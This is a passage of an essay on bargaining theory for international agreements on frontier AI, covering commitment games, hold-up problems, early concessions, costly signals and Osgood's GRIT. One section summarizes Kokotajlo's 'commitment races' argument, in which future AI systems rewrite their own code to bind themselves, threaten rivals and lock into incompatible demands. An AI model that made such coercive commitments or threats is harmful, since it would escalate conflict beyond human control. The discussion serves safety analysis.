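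An agreement between two parties would add a total surplus of 1 to their outside options. Both know the size of the surplus, so neither can bluff about it. Each party either stays flexible or tries to commit to taking the entire surplus, without seeing the other's choice. Each attempt holds with probability q, independently of the other. An attempt might fail because a legislature changes its mind or a leader finds an excuse to retreat. If neither party has a commitment that holds, they split the surplus equally. If only one does, that party takes the entire surplus and the other gets only its outside option. If both do, there is no deal.

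| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected share of the surplus | If q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | Stay flexible | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Try to commit | Stay flexible | (1 + q)/2 | 0.80 |
| Stay flexible | Try to commit | (1 − q)/2 | 0.20 |
| Try to commit | Try to commit | (1 − q²)/2 | 0.32 |

When both parties try to commit at q = 0.6, there is a 24 percent chance that a given party's commitment holds while the other's fails, which gives that party the entire surplus. There is a 16 percent chance that both commitments fail, which gives it half. Its expected share of the surplus is therefore 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32.

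Each party does better by trying to commit, whether its rival stays flexible (0.80 rather than 0.50) or also tries to commit (0.32 rather than 0.20). So both try. They deadlock with probability q², or 36 percent, and each expects 0.32 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both stayed flexible. The negotiation is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, even if the race the parties are negotiating about is not.

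A and B, whose surplus is 35 units, therefore each expect to gain 11.2 units instead of 17.5. More reliable commitments make the outcome worse. At q = 0.9, the probability of deadlock is 81 percent, and each party expects less than a tenth of the surplus.

### When the result holds

Instead of demanding everything or nothing, the parties could each commit to half, and those commitments would be compatible. Whether they last depends on q. If q is 0.3 and the rival commits to half, a party that demands everything expects 0.56, so it has a reason to do so. If q is 0.6, it expects only 0.44, less than the half it would get by matching its rival's commitment. This fits Crawford's finding that when commitments are unlikely to succeed, both sides make aggressive demands in the only equilibrium.

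Even the equal arrangement can break down if committing leaves a party slightly worse off. A party whose rival has committed to half will get half whether or not it commits, so it can stay flexible and avoid that loss. But a rival that faces a flexible party does better to demand everything, and the first party then does better to try the same. Ellingsen and Miettinen showed in 2008 that, for this reason, a small loss from committing can make deadlock considerably more likely.

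The prediction changes if commitments never fail. Committing against a committed rival is then pointless, so one party may take everything while the other yields. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) find that the only equilibrium in which both parties behave alike will probably end in disagreement. In the simplified game, if committing costs 0.02, each party commits 96 percent of the time and they deadlock 92 percent of the time. Allowing the parties to pay each other does not help.

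Deadlock also requires that each party commit without knowing whether the other has, because if B sees that A has bound itself, B can yield. The parties must also be unable to retreat easily. Dutta (2011) explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that in Crawford's model each party can back down, but at a loss whose size only it knows. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) write in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that models in which those losses are known, and each party chooses whether to accept them, typically predict agreement, with commitments affecting who gets what.

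Many real commitments weaken with time, as governments fall and publics lose interest. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, model commitments that end at random moments. The parties begin with incompatible demands and wait until one party's commitment ends, then agree. The terms are more equal when commitments decay faster. The party whose commitment ends first could commit again and hold out, so its rival has to offer at least what holding out would be worth, and holding out is worth more when the rival's own commitment may soon end. Suppose delay reduces the value of a deal at a rate of 50 percent a year. In a simple version of the model, if commitments last one year on average, the party that yields gets 0.40 of the surplus and the other gets 0.60. If they last three years, the split is 0.29 to 0.71, and the average wait rises from 6 months to 18.

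Delay also depends on the number of parties and how many of them must consent. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, three or more parties may each try to commit to rejecting any share below some threshold. One of them, chosen at random, then proposes a division. If all must consent, an equilibrium with delay always exists, and delay gets worse as more parties join. If the rules require the consent of all but one, or fewer, the delay disappears, because a party that demands too much can be left out and so each has a reason to ask for less.

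That remedy has limited use for frontier AI. A group of twenty states could leave out a small one, but an agreement without the United States or China would lose most of its purpose. Miettinen and Vanberg also set aside the harm that a majority's decision can do to those outside the majority.

### What people do with the power to commit

Chlaß and Miettinen tested the theory with 288 students in Jena, Germany, who bargained in pairs over 12 euros. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In some sessions the responder could first commit irreversibly to refusing any amount below a chosen minimum. In others, both players could commit at the same time. Each student played 16 rounds, with a new partner every time.

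A purely selfish responder should have committed to demanding 10 euros, which would have left the proposer with 2 euros, the same as after a rejection, but no one did this. The average commitment was about 6.4 euros, just over half the total. When both players could commit, almost all of them eventually demanded 5 or 6 euros, and incompatible commitments almost disappeared. By the last round, agreement in these games was about 26 percentage points more likely than in games without commitments. When only responders could commit, it was about 21 points more likely than in games without commitments.

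Commitment can evidently help people settle on a fair division, which is a serious problem for the more pessimistic models. But these players were dividing 12 euros, which has an obvious midpoint, and they had many rounds to find it. Countries that disagree about what is fair have no such midpoint, and they may have only one attempt. The experiment suggests that greedy commitments are not inevitable, but it is weaker evidence that governments would avoid them.

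### Pretending to be immovable

A party does not need to bind itself if others suspect that it never gives in. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study negotiations in which each side might be obstinate, making one demand and accepting nothing less. Parties that are not obstinate can pretend to be, and each then waits for the other to give in first.

Suppose both parties demand 0.6 of the surplus, so whichever yields gets 0.4. Each month of delay reduces a party's payoff by 5 percent, and each initially believes there is a 5 percent chance that the other will never yield. Waiting one more month lowers a party's payoff by about 0.02, but if the rival yields, the party gains an extra 0.2. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the rival has at least a 10 percent chance of yielding that month. In equilibrium, each party yields at about this rate.

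The longer neither party gives in, the more each believes that the other is immovable. The probability each assigns to this rises from 5 percent at the start to about 17 percent after a year, 55 percent after two, and 100 percent after 30 months, by which time any ordinary party has given in. The average wait is about five months. Each ordinary party expects only 0.4 of the surplus, so delay wastes a fifth of it, even though the chance that both parties really are immovable is just 1 in 400.

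The demands are fixed in this example. *Bargaining and reputation* shows that when parties can choose among many demands, delay disappears as true obstinacy becomes extremely rare. The shares then depend on patience, so if delay hurts B twice as much as A, A gets two thirds. It therefore matters how strongly each side suspects the other of being truly obstinate. A government with a record of walking out of talks could gain from that record even if it now wants a deal, but its rival might respond with the same tactic. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that parties also hold out longer when the agreement will last longer, since there is more to win.

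### Commitment races

If the first party to commit wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this can push them to commit before they know enough to do so safely. He was writing mainly about future AI systems that could bind themselves by rewriting their own code. He has in mind what he calls *consequentialists*, agents that consider only the expected results of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves.

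In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other has done the same. An agent that learns its rival has committed will yield, so it wants to commit before it finds out. The order in which agents learn about each other therefore matters, not the clock time. Schelling similarly noticed that a negotiator who cannot receive messages has an advantage, because no message can deter him from committing.

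Even commitments meant to prevent bullying can conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish unfair demands but define fairness differently. Suppose the systems, A and B, can share 100 units, of which B can use at most 50. The *Nash solution* maximizes the product of their gains and gives them 50 each. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A receives 66.7 and B receives 33.3. If A commits to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their claims add up to 116.7. Each then sees the other as the bully, and their commitments prevent either from backing down.

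One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that they would weigh the benefits of thinking longer, but the race would still make them commit sooner than is good for them collectively. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that AI systems could make firmer commitments than people can, some might be harder to retaliate against, and reputation might restrain them less. He is not certain that the problem is big.

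The second objection is stronger for governments. They can't rewrite their own code, and later leaders can repeal a law or drop a demand. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so bullying one partner may alarm the rest. But no higher authority can stop two states from making incompatible commitments, and in a race to build frontier AI they have little time to discover the mistake.

Another reply is that a party can deter threats by never giving in to them, since a rival that knows this gains nothing by making one. But the rival may have committed itself before finding out, and will then carry out a threat that no longer benefits anyone. The parties may also disagree about which demands count as threats, which leads back to the clash over fairness.

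A more practical proposal is a mandatory waiting period. Each party announces a commitment that is not yet binding, sees what the others have announced, and then confirms or withdraws its own at the end of the period. A government could do this by publishing its demands on a compute cap 60 days before its legislature votes on them. Each party might still hold out for the others to withdraw first, but they would all learn of any incompatible demands while they could still change them.

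## How an irreversible concession changes the rest of the bargain

A waiting period helps parties that can still withdraw what they have announced. A party that has already given something away cannot take it back during that period, and it may have to negotiate everything else from a weaker position.

Blocs A and B can again share 100 units through an agreement. Their outside options are worth 40 and 25, so an equal split of the gain gives A 57.5. Suppose that before any deal, A hands over technical knowledge that moves 15 units of the race's expected value from A to B, and that B keeps it even if the talks fail. A's outside option falls to 25 and B's rises to 40. The gain from agreeing is still 35 units, so each bloc still gets 17.5 on top of its outside option. But A now ends with 42.5 and B with 57.5, so A has lost the full 15 units without compensation.

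B can also gain more from a concession than A loses. If A loses 15 and B gains 20, their outside options become 25 and 45. An agreement is still worth 100, assuming it would have included the same concession anyway, so the gain from agreeing falls from 35 to 30. A gets 25 plus half of that gain, or 40, which is what it could have expected from the race before conceding. The smaller gain also makes the talks more fragile, because bluffing does the most harm when there is little to gain.

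Under an equal split, A's share is half of (*value of an agreement + A's outside option − B's outside option*). A gain in B's outside option therefore reduces A's share as much as an equal loss in A's own. If A could take the knowledge back when talks failed, the outside options would stay at 40 and 25, and A could still demand something in return for the knowledge.

### The hold-up problem

Economists use the term *hold-up problem* for a situation in which a party bears a cost before the terms are settled and cannot recover it if the others refuse to pay. The standard example is a supplier that builds machinery useful to only one customer. Suppose the machinery costs 15 and adds 20 to the value of their trade. Once the supplier has paid for it, the customer can ignore the cost and bargain over the 20. If they split it equally, the supplier gets back 10 and loses 5. A supplier that foresees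 this will not build the machinery unless it adds at least twice what it costs.

Firms can often avoid the problem by signing a contract first. A bloc could avoid it by handing over the knowledge only in exchange for something of equal value. The loss in the example therefore depends on A moving before B has promised anything, and on B keeping the benefit without a deal.

The size of A's loss depends much less on its skill as a negotiator. If A could capture 80 percent of any gain, it would get 68 units without the early concession and 53 with it, so it would still lose 15. When the concession is worth 20 to B, a skilled negotiator loses more than an average one (19 units instead of 17.5), because the concession leaves less gain to divide and the skilled negotiator would have received most of the missing part.

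A less secure assumption is that outside options determine the shares. In some bargaining models, an outside option matters only if it is better than what the party would get by staying in the talks. Two equally patient blocs would then split the 100 units evenly whether their outside options were 40 and 25 or 25 and 40, and A's concession would not affect its share. Those models suit a party that must leave the talks for good to use its alternative, such as a house buyer who buys a different house. Blocs in an AI race keep racing while they talk, so what each expects from the race affects how long it can hold out. This makes the first calculation more relevant.

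### Cutting emissions before a treaty

Environmental economists have studied early concessions closely because governments often consider cutting emissions before other countries agree to do the same. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, analyzed what happens when one of two countries cuts its emissions further than its own interest requires.

If the countries never negotiate, one country's irreversible commitment to cut more leads the other to cut less. Suppose one more unit of cuts by either country benefits each of them by 12 minus the total already cut, and burdens the country making it by the amount that country has already cut. Acting separately, each country cuts 4, the point at which the benefit of another unit (12 − 8) equals the burden (4). If one of them commits to 6, the other does best to cut only 3. Total cuts rise from 8 to 9, because the other country's smaller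 cut offsets half of the 2 extra units.

In Hoel's model, an early cut by one country may raise total emissions if the countries negotiate afterward. The cut reduces the harm the other country would suffer if talks failed, so that country can insist on lighter duties in the treaty. For illustration, two countries that would each have agreed to cut 10 units might settle on 11 for the early mover and 8 for the other, a total of 19 instead of 20. Hoel concludes that environmental groups might be unwise to push their government into unilateral cuts.

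The other country may respond differently in AI. In Hoel's model, countries have less reason to cut pollution when others cut more, because the remaining pollution does less harm. In the race with a shared loss of 10, by contrast, accelerating gains a country 16 units against an accelerating rival and only 6 against a restrained one. One country's restraint therefore gives the other more reason to hold back, because a single reckless developer is enough to cause the disaster. Harms that build up with the number of AI systems in use would be closer to Hoel's case. The weaker bargaining position is a separate problem that can arise with either kind of harm.

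### When costs are private

In *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, Konrad and Thum (2014) found that an early commitment makes agreement less likely when countries do not know each other's costs. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) tested a simple version of Konrad and Thum's model in *To Commit or not to Commit?*.

Two countries each decide whether to restrain their emissions. Each country's restraint is worth 10 units to the other and has a net cost to itself of between 0 and 10, which only it knows. Mutual restraint therefore leaves both better off, but neither would restrain itself alone. One country, the proposer, makes a single offer that may include a payment in either direction. Both restrain themselves if the responder accepts, and neither does if it refuses.

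A proposer with a cost of 4 does best to ask for a payment of 2. The responder accepts if its own cost is below 8, which happens 80 percent of the time if all costs are equally likely. But if the proposer has already committed to restraint, the responder gets its 10 units whether or not it accepts, and will restrain itself only if paid enough to cover its cost. The proposer now does best to offer 5, which succeeds half the time. Offering 7 would succeed 70 percent of the time but leave the proposer a net benefit of only 3 units if accepted.

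Averaged over all possible costs, the chance of agreement falls from 75 percent to 50 percent. Konrad and Thum attribute this to the commitment reducing what the two countries can still gain by cooperating. With less to lose from failure, the proposer bargains harder.

In this version of the model, the proposer's early commitment lowers its own average payoff from 5.8 units to −2.5 and raises the responder's from 2.9 to 11.25, leaving their combined payoff unchanged. The commitment also makes joint restraint less likely, but the average amount of restraint stays the same because the committed country restrains itself even when the talks fail.

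This distinction helps explain why other economists have reached a more favorable verdict. In *Climate Policies with Private Information*, Helm and Wirl (2016) studied a country that negotiates without knowing how much the others are willing to pay for climate protection. Contrary to Hoel's result, they found that committing to emission cuts before the negotiations always lowers total emissions. An early move can make agreement less likely and still lower the total, since the mover's own cut is certain. For AI, the better measure depends on the danger. If one unrestrained developer could cause a catastrophe, the chance that everyone is restrained matters more than the average level of restraint.

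Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction with 360 participants in Magdeburg, Germany, who each played five rounds against different partners. In some sessions, the rules forced the proposer to contribute before bargaining began. The table shows how often the pairs agreed.

| What the players could do | No early commitment | Early commitment |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal ended the round, with no further choices | 72% | 36% |
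| After a refusal, players not yet committed chose whether to contribute | 55% | 47% |
| The same, with a three-minute chat before the offer | 91% | 73% |

The gap in the middle row could be due to chance. It narrowed mainly because agreement became rarer without a commitment. Responders turned down 41 of 122 offers that would have benefited them, perhaps hoping the proposer would contribute anyway and they could benefit without contributing.

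Committed proposers offered too little. Theory predicted an offer of 5 units, but in the first version of the game they offered 0.77 on average. Only 38 of their 150 offers would have left the responder better off, compared with 129 of 150 when nobody had committed. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that proposers who had already contributed thought it unfair to pay as well. A government that has already given something up might feel the same way, and its voters might be even less willing to pay a rival that has done nothing.

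After chatting with a committed proposer, some responders repaid the proposer's sacrifice by accepting a total of 39 offers that cost them money. But the commitment reduced agreement overall. It also reduced how often players told each other their costs, from 71 percent of cases to 42 percent.

The experiment's main weakness is that the proposers had no choice about committing, so their contribution could not show goodwill. Hoffmann and colleagues reply that earlier experiments with voluntary commitments found only moderate reciprocity. They also argue that no participant in this game would have had good reason to volunteer, which is less true of governments that face a danger of their own.

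### Preparing for talks by doing less

If early restraint weakens a negotiating position, a party that expects talks has a reason to do less beforehand. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) models this problem with two regions that choose their environmental policies separately in the first period, then negotiate pollution levels and a payment in the second. A lax policy in the first period makes later cuts more expensive, so it commits a region to pollute more if the talks fail.

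One of their examples concerns replacing polluting equipment. Suppose each of two regions has 100 polluting plants. In each period, cleaning up the first plant costs 1 unit, the second costs 2, and so on. Every plant still polluting at the end does 20 units of harm to each region, or 40 in total.

| When the regions negotiate | Plants each region cleans up in period 1 | In period 2 | Plants still polluting in each region |
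|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Only in period 2 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Never | 20 | 20 | 60 |

A region that expects to negotiate later stops after cleaning up 20 plants because of the hold-up problem. Cleaning up a 21st plant would cost the region 21 units and add 40 units to the value of the later agreement. It would also raise each region's outside option by 20, but these increases cancel out under an equal split, so the region would get back only half of the 40 units, or 20.

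Beccherle and Tirole identify three reasons for holding back. A region that stays dirty makes a breakdown more painful for the other region and so gets better terms, which they call the *brinkmanship effect*. Holding back also prepares the region for a possible breakdown, after which it would pollute more and benefit less from early investment. If each extra ton of pollution does more harm than the last, a region that is sure to pollute heavily also forces the other to clean up more, even without an agreement.

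Late negotiation helps in the example of the plants, but it does not always help. Beccherle and Tirole also consider regions that can sell permits for future pollution before the talks. Permit owners then have a stake in lax limits. With simple linear demand for permits, the extra pollution caused by these sales exactly cancels the reduction from the later agreement. In other cases, the prospect of late talks leads to more pollution than if the regions had never expected to negotiate.

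They advise limiting such maneuvers when an ambitious treaty is not yet possible. Governments that can't yet agree on a compute cap might still agree not to stockpile chips or sign long contracts for computing power while they negotiate. Otherwise, each has a reason to make a later cap more expensive for itself.

### The case for moving first

Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the European Union committed to cutting its emissions by 20 percent from their 1990 level. Beccherle and Tirole report that some observers thought this concession weakened Europe's position and showed too much eagerness for a deal. Others saw it as a sign of good intentions that could get serious talks started. Their model can't show which view is right, because its regions have no private information to reveal.

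*The impact of the unilateral EU commitment on the stability of international climate agreements* simulated the European strategy and found almost no *carbon leakage*, the feared rise in emissions elsewhere that can follow a cut at home.

The models above mostly treat restraint as a sacrifice that benefits others, but an early move can also make an agreement more valuable. Suppose A spends 15 units developing a reliable way to check compliance with a compute cap. The method is useless without a deal but adds 40 units to the value of one. An agreement is now worth 125 units after subtracting the cost, and the outside options are 25 each. A gets 62.5 instead of 57.5, although B gets half of the gain without paying anything.

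Such a move can even create a zone of possible agreement where there was none. If A's outside option were 80 and B's were 25, no agreement worth 100 could satisfy both blocs. After A spent the 15 units, its outside option would fall to 65, B's would stay at 25, and an agreement would be worth 125. A would get 82.5, slightly more than it could have expected from the race. Cheaper ways of complying would help for the same reason. Beccherle and Tirole mention the common argument that strict rules at home encourage new green technology, which might offset some of the harm from strategic delay.

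Early restraint can also change politics at home. Suppose a trial convinced the US senators in the earlier example that the limits did little damage, and the Senate's minimum fell from 55 units to 45. The zone of possible agreement would grow by half, making a deal easier to find. But the president would lose some bargaining power, since he could no longer say that the Senate would refuse less than 55. Melnick and Smith (2024) model climate pledges by two competing parties and find that such pledges can have electoral value. Leaders may therefore benefit from a pledge that no other country reciprocates, even if their own country does not benefit.

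A party's early move may also show others what kind of partner it is. Brandt and Nannerup (2013) show that private information can give a country a reason to invest more in climate policy before an agreement than it otherwise would.

The strongest argument for moving first applies when a bloc gains from reducing the danger even if the other does nothing. Suppose A gives up 15 units to adopt a safety measure that removes a risk of accidents, and removing that risk is worth 20 units to each bloc. A's outside option rises from 40 to 45, and B's from 25 to 45. If a deal would have included the measure anyway, the deal is still worth 100, but A's share falls from 57.5 to 50. A therefore gains 5 units if the talks fail and loses 7.5 if they succeed, so moving first is better for A if the chance of a deal is below 40 percent. A government that doubts there will ever be a treaty has little reason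 to delay such a measure to protect its bargaining position.

The measure also makes failure less harmful for everyone. Without a deal, the blocs now get a combined 90 units instead of 65. A's loss in the negotiations is B's gain, so someone who cares equally about both blocs would want A to act however likely a deal is.

If a deal is certain, the mover gains when the increase in the deal's value, plus the change in its own outside option, is greater than the increase in the rival's outside option. If a deal is uncertain, an early move can also benefit the mover by making a deal more likely, but only if the mover gives up little. Reaching a deal is worth 17.5 units to A. If A gave B 15 units, the chance of a deal would have to rise by 86 percentage points for A to recover what it gave up, compared with 17 points if A gave B 3 units.

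### Three early moves on frontier AI

Suppose A is considering whether to publish its safety methods, delay a training run or open its data centers to inspection. The first consideration is how much of the benefit B would keep if the talks collapsed. The table uses illustrative numbers, explained below, and assumes that the blocs split the gain from a deal equally.

| A's early move | What B keeps | A's payoff if talks fail | A's payoff from a deal |
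|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 40 | 57.5 |
| Publish a method that only prevents accidents | The method | 48 | 56.5 |
| Publish a method that also speeds up development | The method and a faster program | 33 | 41.5 |
| Delay a training run by six weeks | The time | 37 | 54.5 |
| Open data centers to inspection | What the inspectors learned | 33 | 60.5 |

Publishing a safety method is irreversible for bloc A, since bloc B can copy the method and keep using it. But A may want B to have it. Suppose A loses 2 units by publishing, and each bloc gains 10 from safer systems in B's labs. Compared with withholding the method, publishing leaves A 8 units better off if the talks fail and 1 unit worse off if they succeed, so A should publish unless the chance of a deal is above about 89 percent.

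If the method also makes B's models more capable, and this moves another 15 units from A to B, A does much worse with or without a deal. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents and also make the model a better product. A could publish tests that reveal dangerous behavior and withhold techniques that mainly improve performance, but some research will improve both safety and performance.

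When A delays a training run, it cannot get the time back. In the earlier illustration, each month of A's lead was worth 2 units to A, at B's expense. A six-week delay would then move 3 units from A to B, and a deal would leave A 3 units worse off than before. This assumes that B can use all the time. If a chip shortage limits B, or if A keeps improving its algorithms during the delay, B gains less. If only one company in A stops, some of the advantage also goes to its domestic competitors.

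Delay by itself adds nothing to the value of a deal. It benefits A overall if A uses the time for safety work worth more than 3 units, or if the delay makes agreement sufficiently more likely. The loss from delay grows with each further month, so A can limit it by resuming training if B does nothing.

Inspection is only partly reversible, because A can send the inspectors home but can't take back what they learned. Suppose A spends 3 units on preparations, and the inspectors learn secrets that move another 4 units from A to B. If the visits also show that both blocs could rely on inspections to enforce a cap, they might add 20 units to the value of an agreement. If A gets 10 of those units, it gains 3 overall when there is a deal but loses 7 if the talks collapse. Opening the data centers before a deal therefore makes sense if the chance of a deal is above 70 percent, whereas publishing an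 accident-prevention method makes the most sense when a deal is unlikely.

The inspectors' findings could also help A. If B had believed that A's lead was three months and the visits convinced it that the lead was 12 months, B would lower its estimate of its outside option from 33 units to 15. Evidence of a smaller lead would have the opposite effect. A can reduce what B keeps by letting inspectors count chips and read electricity meters without seeing the models, provided this is enough to convince B that a cap could be enforced.

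## When a concession is returned: signals, reciprocity and small steps

An early concession weakens bloc A's bargaining position if bloc B keeps the benefit and gives nothing back. But B may make a concession in return, partly because it learns something about A from the first one. If B refuses to sign a limit on frontier AI mainly because it suspects that A would cheat, good evidence of A's intentions could be worth more to both blocs than what A gave up.

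### What a concession must cost to be believed

Suppose B would sign if it trusted A. The deal is worth 17.5 units to a sincere A. An A that plans to cheat would gain more from being trusted, say 25 units, because B would hold back while A raced in secret. A promises to publish a yearly safety report, which lowers its payoff by 2 units. Either kind of A would accept that loss to gain B's trust, so B cannot tell from the promise whether A is sincere.

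A could instead let inspectors monitor its largest data centers for six months before the deal. A sincere A would lose 10 units from delays and lost secrets. A cheating A would lose 30, because it would also have to abandon the secret training it had planned. A sincere A accepts the monitoring, since 10 is less than 17.5, and a cheating A refuses, since 30 is more than 25, so B can tell them apart.

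To be convincing, a concession has to hurt a cheater more than it hurts a sincere party, so expense alone is not enough. If A gave away 20 units in cash, a sincere A would lose more than the deal is worth to it, while a cheating A would still come out 5 units ahead.

Andrew Kydd explained how this difference can arise. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) concludes that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd developed the argument further in a 2005 book, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) restates that version. In that version, both kinds of party lose equally when a rival exploits their restraint, but only a hostile party gains by exploiting a rival, so only a hostile party gives up that gain when it holds back.

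The model has two rounds. In each round, two parties simultaneously choose restraint or racing, and after the first round each sees what the other did. The payoffs below are those of Yoder and Haynes multiplied by ten.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff to a sincere party | Payoff to a cheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 20 | 10 |
| Race | Restraint | 10 | 20 |
| Race | Race | 0 | 0 |
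| Restraint | Race | −10 | −10 |

Two sincere parties are in an assurance game, but neither knows whether its rival is sincere. In a single round, a sincere party would hold back only if it thought its rival at least 50 percent likely to be sincere. If two sincere parties each put that chance at one third, both would race, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

A first round with different stakes can help them. The next table shows what each kind of party expects over both rounds when the first round is a fifth as important as the second, equally important, or three times as important. It assumes that a sincere rival holds back in the first round and, in the second, trusts only a party that also held back in the first.

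| Stakes of the first round, relative to the second | Sincere party holds back | Sincere party races | Cheater holds back | Cheater races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 20.0 |

When the first round matters little, a cheater holds back just as a sincere party does, because it wants to be trusted when the stakes rise. When the rounds are equally important, a sincere party still holds back, but a cheater prefers to exploit its rival at once. When the first round is three times as important, even a sincere party finds restraint too risky. A trial limit on small training runs might therefore fail to show whether a party is sincere, and a limit on the largest runs might be too dangerous to try first.

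If t is the chance that the rival is sincere, and t is below one half, the first round separates sincere parties from insincere ones when its relative stakes are between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). If t is one third, the stakes can be anywhere from 0.67 to 2. The upper limit is always above the lower one, which supports Kydd's claim that sincere parties can find a suitable signal however little they trust each other. But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. At 10 percent trust, the stakes must be between 0.20 and 0.25, and governments could not measure the importance of an AI safeguard that precisely.

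Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University. The computer paired players at random and made each one sincere or hostile by setting their payoffs. These reached $1 in the second round. Players knew the chance that their partner was sincere, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The relative stakes of the first round ranged from 0.2 to 2.

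As Kydd predicted, a cooperative first move was a stronger sign of sincerity when the stakes were higher. Sincere players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes, but almost 85 percent at the highest. Players also became more confident in a partner who had taken a bigger risk. Pairs of sincere players cooperated most often in the second round when the first round had intermediate stakes.

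Players cooperated much less than Kydd's model predicts, however. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts mutual cooperation for all sincere pairs. When players began with a one-third chance of meeting a sincere partner, sincere pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Low initial trust was a greater obstacle than Kydd's theory allows. Yoder and Haynes designed this as an easy test in which players knew the payoffs and the odds, but negotiators on AI would know neither.

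### Osgood's plan for returning concessions

The psychologist Charles Osgood had already proposed a practical method for the United States and the Soviet Union in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. It works roughly as follows:

1. One side announces that it will try to reduce tension through a series of its own steps.
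2. It announces each step in advance and presents it as part of the series.
3. It invites the other side to respond, but does not make the step depend on a promise to do so.
4. It carries out the step on schedule, in a way that the other side can check.
5. It continues for some time even without a response, and chooses steps in different areas so that they do not add up to a serious weakness in any one of them.
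6. It keeps its ability to retaliate. If the other side exploits a step, it responds firmly, but only enough to restore the previous position.
7. If the other side reciprocates, it takes steps that involve more risk.

One side begins with small unilateral pledges, which it carries out whatever its rival does. Its larger steps then depend on the rival's response. Announcing each step in advance makes it harder for the rival to dismiss it as an accident, and keeping the power to retaliate limits what the first side can lose. Kennedy's and Gorbachev's pauses in nuclear testing are the usual historical comparisons.

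A government could adapt the plan to AI by announcing a year of disclosures about dangerous model behavior, publishing the first in January and the second in April, and inviting its rival to publish its own. It would not have to slow its largest training runs until the rival responded.

From the 1970s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested parts of the plan in the laboratory. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a scripted opponent. In the GRIT condition, the opponent announced that it would cooperate, did so, and retaliated only in a limited way when participants took advantage. Participants generally cooperated more with this opponent than with one that copied their last move or one that cooperated half the time. But the scripted opponent had nothing to lose, so these experiments are better evidence of how people respond to GRIT than of whether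 a government would dare to start it.

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman looked for reciprocity between real governments. They used three sets of event data, which record what governments publicly did to each other and score each action from very hostile to very cooperative. The data tracked the United States, the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War, so there were six directions in which one country could respond to another. Their statistical model predicted each country's actions from its own past behavior and that of the other two.

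Goldstein and Freeman found that reciprocity was common, but that governments also tended to continue their past behavior. If habit is strong, one friendly gesture may have little effect on a rival, and in their simulations, a sustained series of cooperative moves worked better than a single one. Event data miss secret offers, and two governments can become friendlier at the same time for reasons other than reciprocity. Even so, the study makes it difficult to argue that great powers ignore each other's restraint.

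*Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which strict reciprocity, or returning every move exactly, gives hostile parties a strong reason to cooperate. This is useful in the short run, but it makes their cooperation less informative. If B knows that A will match each safety inspection and punish each refusal, B may accept inspections whatever it intends to do later. A would learn more about B under a looser policy, but would lose some cooperation that strict reciprocity could have secured.

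### When a rival sees weakness or necessity

A rival may draw the wrong conclusion from a concession. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a party trying to reassure a rival wants to show that their goals are compatible, whereas a party bargaining hard wants to seem difficult to satisfy. A bloc negotiating AI limits has to do both. If A slows its own training, B may conclude that A sincerely wants a limit, but also that A would accept worse terms to get one.

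B may also think A had no choice. A company that is short of chips gives up little by postponing a training run. Yoder finds this problem especially serious for rising powers, because a hostile state that is still weak has good reason to behave well until it is stronger. If Chinese developers accepted a compute cap while export controls kept them below it, Washington would learn little about what they would do with more chips.

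A third difficulty is that the rival may not know which issue motivated the move. Beijing might admit inspectors because it fears losing control of AI, or because it wants better terms on trade. In the second case, the rival learns little from this cooperation about how Beijing would treat a treaty on AI.

Osgood's plan partly answers the charge of weakness. A party that keeps its power to retaliate, and uses it once when a rival takes advantage, shows that its restraint has limits. It can also be generous about disclosure while staying firm about the level of a cap. If the first step is small, a rival that exploits it gains little and shows how it responds to restraint.

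The charge that a concession was made only out of necessity is harder to answer. The best evidence against it is restraint that continues after the constraint has gone, as when a company receives its new chips and still keeps to the limit. This evidence may arrive late, and a patient cheater might wait even longer before breaking the limit. Yoder concludes only that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve, not that it is impossible.

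### Why irreversible steps have to be gradual

*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) analyzes a game between two parties who have no doubt about each other's intentions. In every round, each party chooses a level of cooperation and can never lower it afterward. Each loses from its own cooperation and gains from the other's, and both know this. Disarmament is one of the paper's examples, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed.

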